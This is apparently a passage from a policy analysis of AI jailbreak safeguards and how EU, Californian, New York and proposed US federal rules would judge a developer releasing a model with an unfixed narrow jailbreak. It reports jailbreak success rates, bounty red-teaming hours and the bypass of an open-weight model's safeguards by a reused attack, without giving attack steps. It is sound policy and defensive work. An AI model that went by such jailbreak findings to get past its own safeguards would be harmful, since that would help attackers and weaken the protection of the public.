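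The case for relaxing safeguards depends on whether the weaker model can do the same job. An attacker who needs Fable 5's skill at writing exploits can't buy it with a $58 jailbreak of a less capable model, so Anthropic's safeguards still matter for tasks only its model can do. In August 2026, *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not*, a monthly ranking by the security company F5, put Fable 5 first for both capability and security. A developer whose model is the most capable has the least reason to relax its safeguards, even if they are already the strongest.

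For tasks that several models can do, a strict developer gets less protection for its effort. But if each developer relaxed its safeguards because the others' were weak, the lowest price of a jailbreak would never rise. That is a reason to want a shared rule, though a voluntary one may fall short. If three of the four companies met the standard and the fourth did not, an attacker who knew which one had failed would pay the same as before. FAR.AI's leaderboard makes that company easier to identify, although it withholds the details of the jailbreaks.

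Gleave has dismissed the idea that AI companies can regulate themselves through voluntary commitments. His results partly support him, because two large companies had not applied existing defences well enough. But the results also show that companies can reach the minimum without being forced to, as Anthropic and OpenAI did after more than a year of work on layered safeguards.

### Models that anyone can download

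A minimum for hosted models doesn't cover models that attackers can run themselves. FAR.AI tested none of these, and most of the defences it recommends don't protect a downloaded copy.

The researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the open-weight model whose safeguards FAR.AI had broken in May, to write harmful requests and sample answers for their test. They chose other open-weight models to rate the requests because proprietary models often refused.

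F5 found in August that downloadable models were catching up with the best closed models in capability but not in security. Newer models can have the same weakness that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they reused one simple attack unchanged.

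A common minimum would therefore raise the lowest price only for abilities that no downloadable model has yet. If downloadable models are four to eight months behind, as the UK institute estimates, the minimum would protect each new ability for about that long. Once a downloadable model can do the same work, developers can't justify lasting restrictions on a hosted model by pointing to its safeguards alone.

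### Later results

Anthropic attributed its result to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not answer a journalist's request for comment.

SpaceXAI's safeguards may have improved since. Grok 4.5 entered F5's ranking in last place in August, and a later edition, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks Grok 4.7 High third. F5 and FAR.AI use different methods, so the higher ranking doesn't show that Grok 4.7 would meet the Minimal Standard. But it is consistent with FAR.AI's claim that a developer can fix such weaknesses with known defences.

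Google has also released a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past the chemical and biological misuse safeguards of each of 54 models. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon's rate was 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons, while the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4% for chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker making ten attempts on chemical weapons would succeed at least once about 44% of the time with Google's model and 13% with OpenAI's. These figures can't be compared with FAR.AI's prices, because succeeding once on one request is far easier than finding a universal jailbreak. They do suggest that the gap between developers remained four months later, and that even the model with stronger safeguards could be jailbroken.

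## What laws and government reviews require developers to show

FAR.AI wants every developer to meet a common minimum standard, but none of the main European and American rules in force in December 2026 sets one. Most let developers test their own safeguards and decide whether the results are good enough, then require some kind of report.

To compare the rules, suppose a large developer is about to launch a hosted model that could help with serious cyberattacks. Bounty participants have attacked its safeguards for 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The developer knows of one narrow jailbreak, which gets the model to write exploits for a single type of software flaw, but hasn't fixed it yet.

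| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Evidence about safeguards | Who judges it | Can anyone stop the release? | Reports after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | A voluntary way to meet binding rules | Tests of how attackers could get past the safeguards, and reasons why the remaining risk is acceptable | The developer, then the EU's AI Office | Not beforehand, but the Commission can order a recall | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
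| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A published safety framework, and a summary of each model's risk assessments | The developer | No | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed, but not in force until 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | The developer, under rules that a new state office can write | No | Safety incidents within 72 hours |
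| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | In force, but voluntary for developers | None | The National Security Agency (NSA) judges the model's capability, not its safeguards | No | None |
| CAISI's testing agreements | Voluntary | Whatever CAISI and the developer agree to test | CAISI advises, and the developer decides | No | No general duty |

### The EU's code of practice

The European Commission (2025) published its code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Developers that don't follow the code must still comply with the Act, but can prove it in another way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules apply to new models released from 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only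 the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models. Developers who sign it accept that assessing and reducing risks will often require "at least the state of the art", and that they must keep checking whether their safeguards work. They write their own criteria for acceptable risk, with some allowance for uncertainty, and may release only models that meet those criteria. They also send the AI Office a report, close to a safety case, that explains why the risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation invalid.

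In the example, the developer would have to explain in writing why it can accept the open jailbreak and any universal jailbreaks that the bounty missed. The bounty results alone would be weak support, because by the 3/*N* rule, 1,000 hours without a discovery is compatible with an average rate of one universal jailbreak every 333 hours. The code also normally calls for independent outside evaluators, so the developer's own bounty would not be enough.

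The developer could then release the model without waiting for approval. If the AI Office later found the explanation inadequate, the Commission could demand access to the model, order a recall or impose a fine of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide turnover. This gives developers a reason to write a report that will still look reasonable after something goes wrong. But the Commission would judge the developer partly by criteria the developer had chosen.

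An open jailbreak isn't a serious incident under the code, because nobody has been harmed. The developer would still have to update its report if the jailbreak undermined its reasons for releasing the model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53*, these companies must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

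The framework has to describe how the company reduces such risks and how it uses outsiders to check its safeguards. The law doesn't specify how good the safeguards must be, but it requires the company to follow its own framework. This rewards vagueness, because a company that promises only "appropriate mitigations" probably can't be caught breaking its promise, as it could be if it had promised to fix every jailbreak rated CJS-2 or above before launch.

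The imagined developer could therefore launch in California with the jailbreak unfixed, unless its own framework forbids this. It would have to publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. It also couldn't make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company might break the law if it advertised 1,000 hours of testing but hid that the testers had attacked an older model. Anthropic disclosed this about the public bounty it ran before the Fable 5 launch.

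New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), developers will have to file disclosures, publish detailed documents on how they manage risk, and report safety incidents. These requirements would not yet apply if the imagined developer released its model in December 2026. From January 2027, it would have to do roughly what California already requires, but with less time to report an incident.

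The main difference is that New York can add more detailed requirements later. The law gives rulemaking powers to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office might require developers to publish, for example, which version of a model the testers attacked.

The penalties are small in both states. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer.

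SB 315, which the Illinois legislature passed in 2026, goes further than the laws in California and New York. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes independent audits as the main feature that distinguishes it from those laws.

### The executive order and CAISI

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mainly with cyber defence. It requires agencies to develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the NSA then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a framework under which developers can voluntarily give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

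The benchmark measures capability, so neither the 1,000 bounty hours nor the open jailbreak would affect whether the imagined model is covered. The developer could release the model without offering it to the government. The order expressly rules out using this framework to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, compared the signed order with a draft from May, which would have allowed up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The length of access matters if the government uses the time to attack the safeguards. Five full-time testers could put in about 860 hours in 30 days. If they found no universal jailbreak, the 3/*N* rule would give an upper limit of one jailbreak per 290 hours of testing. If the same team had 90 days and still found none, the limit would fall to one per 860 hours.

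CAISI's work comes closer to attacking safeguards. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In the example, CAISI could try to widen the narrow jailbreak into a universal one, and the developer would learn much more from that than from another month of bounty submissions. But CAISI couldn't require the developer to wait for the results before releasing the model.

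Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 offline. A developer could therefore comply with every rule in the table and still lose access to its own market because of a narrow jailbreak.

### The FRONTIER Act

Two proposals would give the US government explicit power to stop a release on safety grounds. Neither had become law by early December 2026. The main one is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill on AI risks, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as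 Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

Under the bill, the largest developers would have to hire an independent evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would judge whether the developer's safeguards and practices achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It would report at least every six months, and within seven days if new information overturned an earlier favourable finding.

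Under the bill, the evaluator couldn't block a release, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, before the department had finished its technical assessment. A final order would last 90 days and be renewable. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence, and a court could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Officials couldn't use other powers to limit a model on the same grounds, so the bill would probably prevent a repeat of the June directive.

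The imagined developer would probably get a recommendation to fix the narrow jailbreak, and could launch in the meantime. If the jailbreak later proved worse than it looked, the Secretary could restrict only the dangerous use, or only customers the developer hadn't vetted. That is clearly better than an order that shuts a model off for everyone.

The bill also handles comparisons with existing tools better than the CJS scale does. It excludes harm from information that is publicly available in a similar form, but only if the source isn't another foundation model, so a developer couldn't excuse a jailbreak by pointing to a rival's weaker model.

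However, the bill has a significant gap in what developers must report. They would have 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", but the definition covers stolen model weights, loss of control, certain kinds of deception by a model, and catastrophic harm that has already happened. A developer that discovered a universal jailbreak wouldn't have to report it under this rule unless one of those things followed. The evaluator might report it, if it knew about the jailbreak. States couldn't fill the gap, because the bill would stop them from imposing new duties on developers to report a "material failure of a safety mitigation".

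### Anthropic's draft and its critics

In October 2026 Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

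According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the department would have to petition a federal court to block a model. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

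There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because a judge would have required officials to explain the security concern behind the June order.

But in the imagined release, the outcome would depend largely on who has the burden of proof, because the developer can't prove that no universal jailbreak exists, and the government can't prove from one narrow jailbreak that a catastrophe is imminent. The developer would have to keep testing if it had to show that the model is safe, but would go ahead with the launch if the government had to show that the model is dangerous. A court might not have convincing evidence until an attack had begun.

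Critics also want the government to license evaluators. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI argued that evaluators who certify themselves will compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. If each evaluator independently had an even chance of approving a borderline model, a developer that could try three of them would get at least one approval about 88% of the time. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to show that they are independent of the industry, and they could lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected.

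Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year after the first suitable licence was issued to hire an evaluator. If Congress passed the bill in February 2027 and the department issued that licence when its rules were due in August, the first evaluations might not start until August 2028. By comparison, Anthropic released Fable 5 and two successors within five months.

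Another problem with Anthropic's draft is that it provides no way to update the rules. It would override many state laws on advanced AI without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or safe models. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, argued that if Congress overrides state safety laws, it should at least create a federal system that can change over time. Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security and on models that escape containment better than those in the FRONTIER Act.

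Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" it had advocated since June. After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He also suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections.

### Amodei's call for mandatory testing

Dario Amodei has asked for stronger rules than the leaked draft contains. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that measures such as transparency laws "are not enough", though they had seemed to be all that was politically possible. The same week, Anthropic proposed a framework that would require independent testing of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations by companies above certain revenue or spending levels. Quartz (2026) reported that the framework would also give the government legal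 authority to block or delay dangerous releases.

Ortutay reported that Amodei's November essay called for "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license". On licensing, he is closer to the critics of his company's October draft than to the draft. He also wants the government to block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

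Under such a law, the imagined developer would have to let government or licensed testers attack the model. Whether the developer could then launch it would depend on what counts as a corresponding improvement. If the new model could do three times as much damage as the last one, a regulator might require that attackers need three times as long to jailbreak it, which the developer might achieve. Or the regulator might require the developer to fix every known jailbreak before launch, which it would fail to do.

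Mandatory tests can also have little effect if the testers are short of staff. A separate proposal would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but wouldn't let it block them, and a developer could launch anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised this proposal, pointing out that the strength of the requirement depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up.

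### Thresholds, judgement or disclosure

A law could instead set a fixed pass mark, such as 1,000 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak. Developers would know the standard in advance, outsiders could check whether they had met it, and commercial or political pressure couldn't change it at the last minute. A fixed mark would also prevent disputes like the one over Fable 5, in which each side applied a different standard to the same finding.

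The main objection is that nobody knows which number corresponds to an acceptable risk, and developers can meet a number without being safe. Suppose novices find a universal jailbreak in a system once every 3,000 hours on average, and experts once every 100. A developer that hires novices will pass a 1,000-hour test about 72% of the time. With the same safeguards, a developer that hires experts will almost never pass. The law could specify who must do the testing, but that rule would soon need updating to account for automated attacks.

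Case-by-case judgement avoids this because an evaluator can ask who the testers were, what the open jailbreak does and how quickly the developer can fix it. Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act, praises the bill for not fixing a single testing method in law. The bill instead licenses competing evaluators, who can improve their methods. But judgement is less predictable, because two competent evaluators may disagree about the same evidence. It also requires more access to companies. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that some in the industry had objected to the House proposal's auditing and data-sharing requirements.

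Supporters of disclosure point out that the government doesn't need to know the right test. Companies publish what they did, and researchers, customers and journalists can compare their practices. California chose this approach in SB 53, after its governor vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024. A State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "very light-touch", with transparency as the means of ensuring safety. Disclosure puts little burden on companies and still allows for better rules later.

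The weakness of disclosure is that nobody has to act on it. A developer could legally disclose an unfixed jailbreak and launch the model the same day. Disclosure works best when readers can punish a bad result, for example by choosing another supplier, but most of the people at risk from a cyberattack or a biological weapon aren't the developer's customers.

A law could also combine these approaches by setting a fixed minimum amount of testing, leaving the release decision to a licensed evaluator and requiring the developer to publish the reasons. Amodei's proposals include elements of all three.

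### Evidence that attackers could use

Any requirement to publish evidence must account for the evidence that would help attackers. If the imagined developer described its unfixed jailbreak in detail, anyone could use it until the repair was ready. Publishing the exact questions in a test, or the scores at which a classifier blocks a request, could also help attackers find weaknesses.

Most of the rules let different readers see different amounts of information. Under the EU code, the AI Office gets the full report and the public gets at most a summary. California lets companies redact published documents to protect security or trade secrets if they explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the unredacted versions to the Commerce Department. If officials thought a company had hidden too much of an evaluator's report, they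 could have the redactions reviewed within 30 days. Such reports would also be exempt from public-records requests.

Confidential review lets a qualified person see the actual jailbreak without making it public. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for rigorous outside assessment of this kind at leading AI companies. Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" would let reviewers look for evidence themselves instead of depending on what the company chose to send.

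When a review is confidential, the public has to trust the reviewers. Outsiders couldn't check CAISI's reported verdict on Fable 5's safeguards, for example. Confidentiality also means fewer people can notice a mistake. A government office that collects reports of unfixed jailbreaks also becomes a target for the attackers it is trying to stop.

Much of the useful evidence isn't dangerous to publish, though. The imagined developer could disclose that outside testers had spent 1,000 hours on the release version and how experienced they were. It could also disclose how often the safeguards blocked harmless requests, and that one narrow jailbreak remained unfixed, along with its severity. None of this would tell an attacker how to reproduce the jailbreak. A reviewer who had seen the technique could confirm the severity rating, and the developer could publish the details after fixing it.
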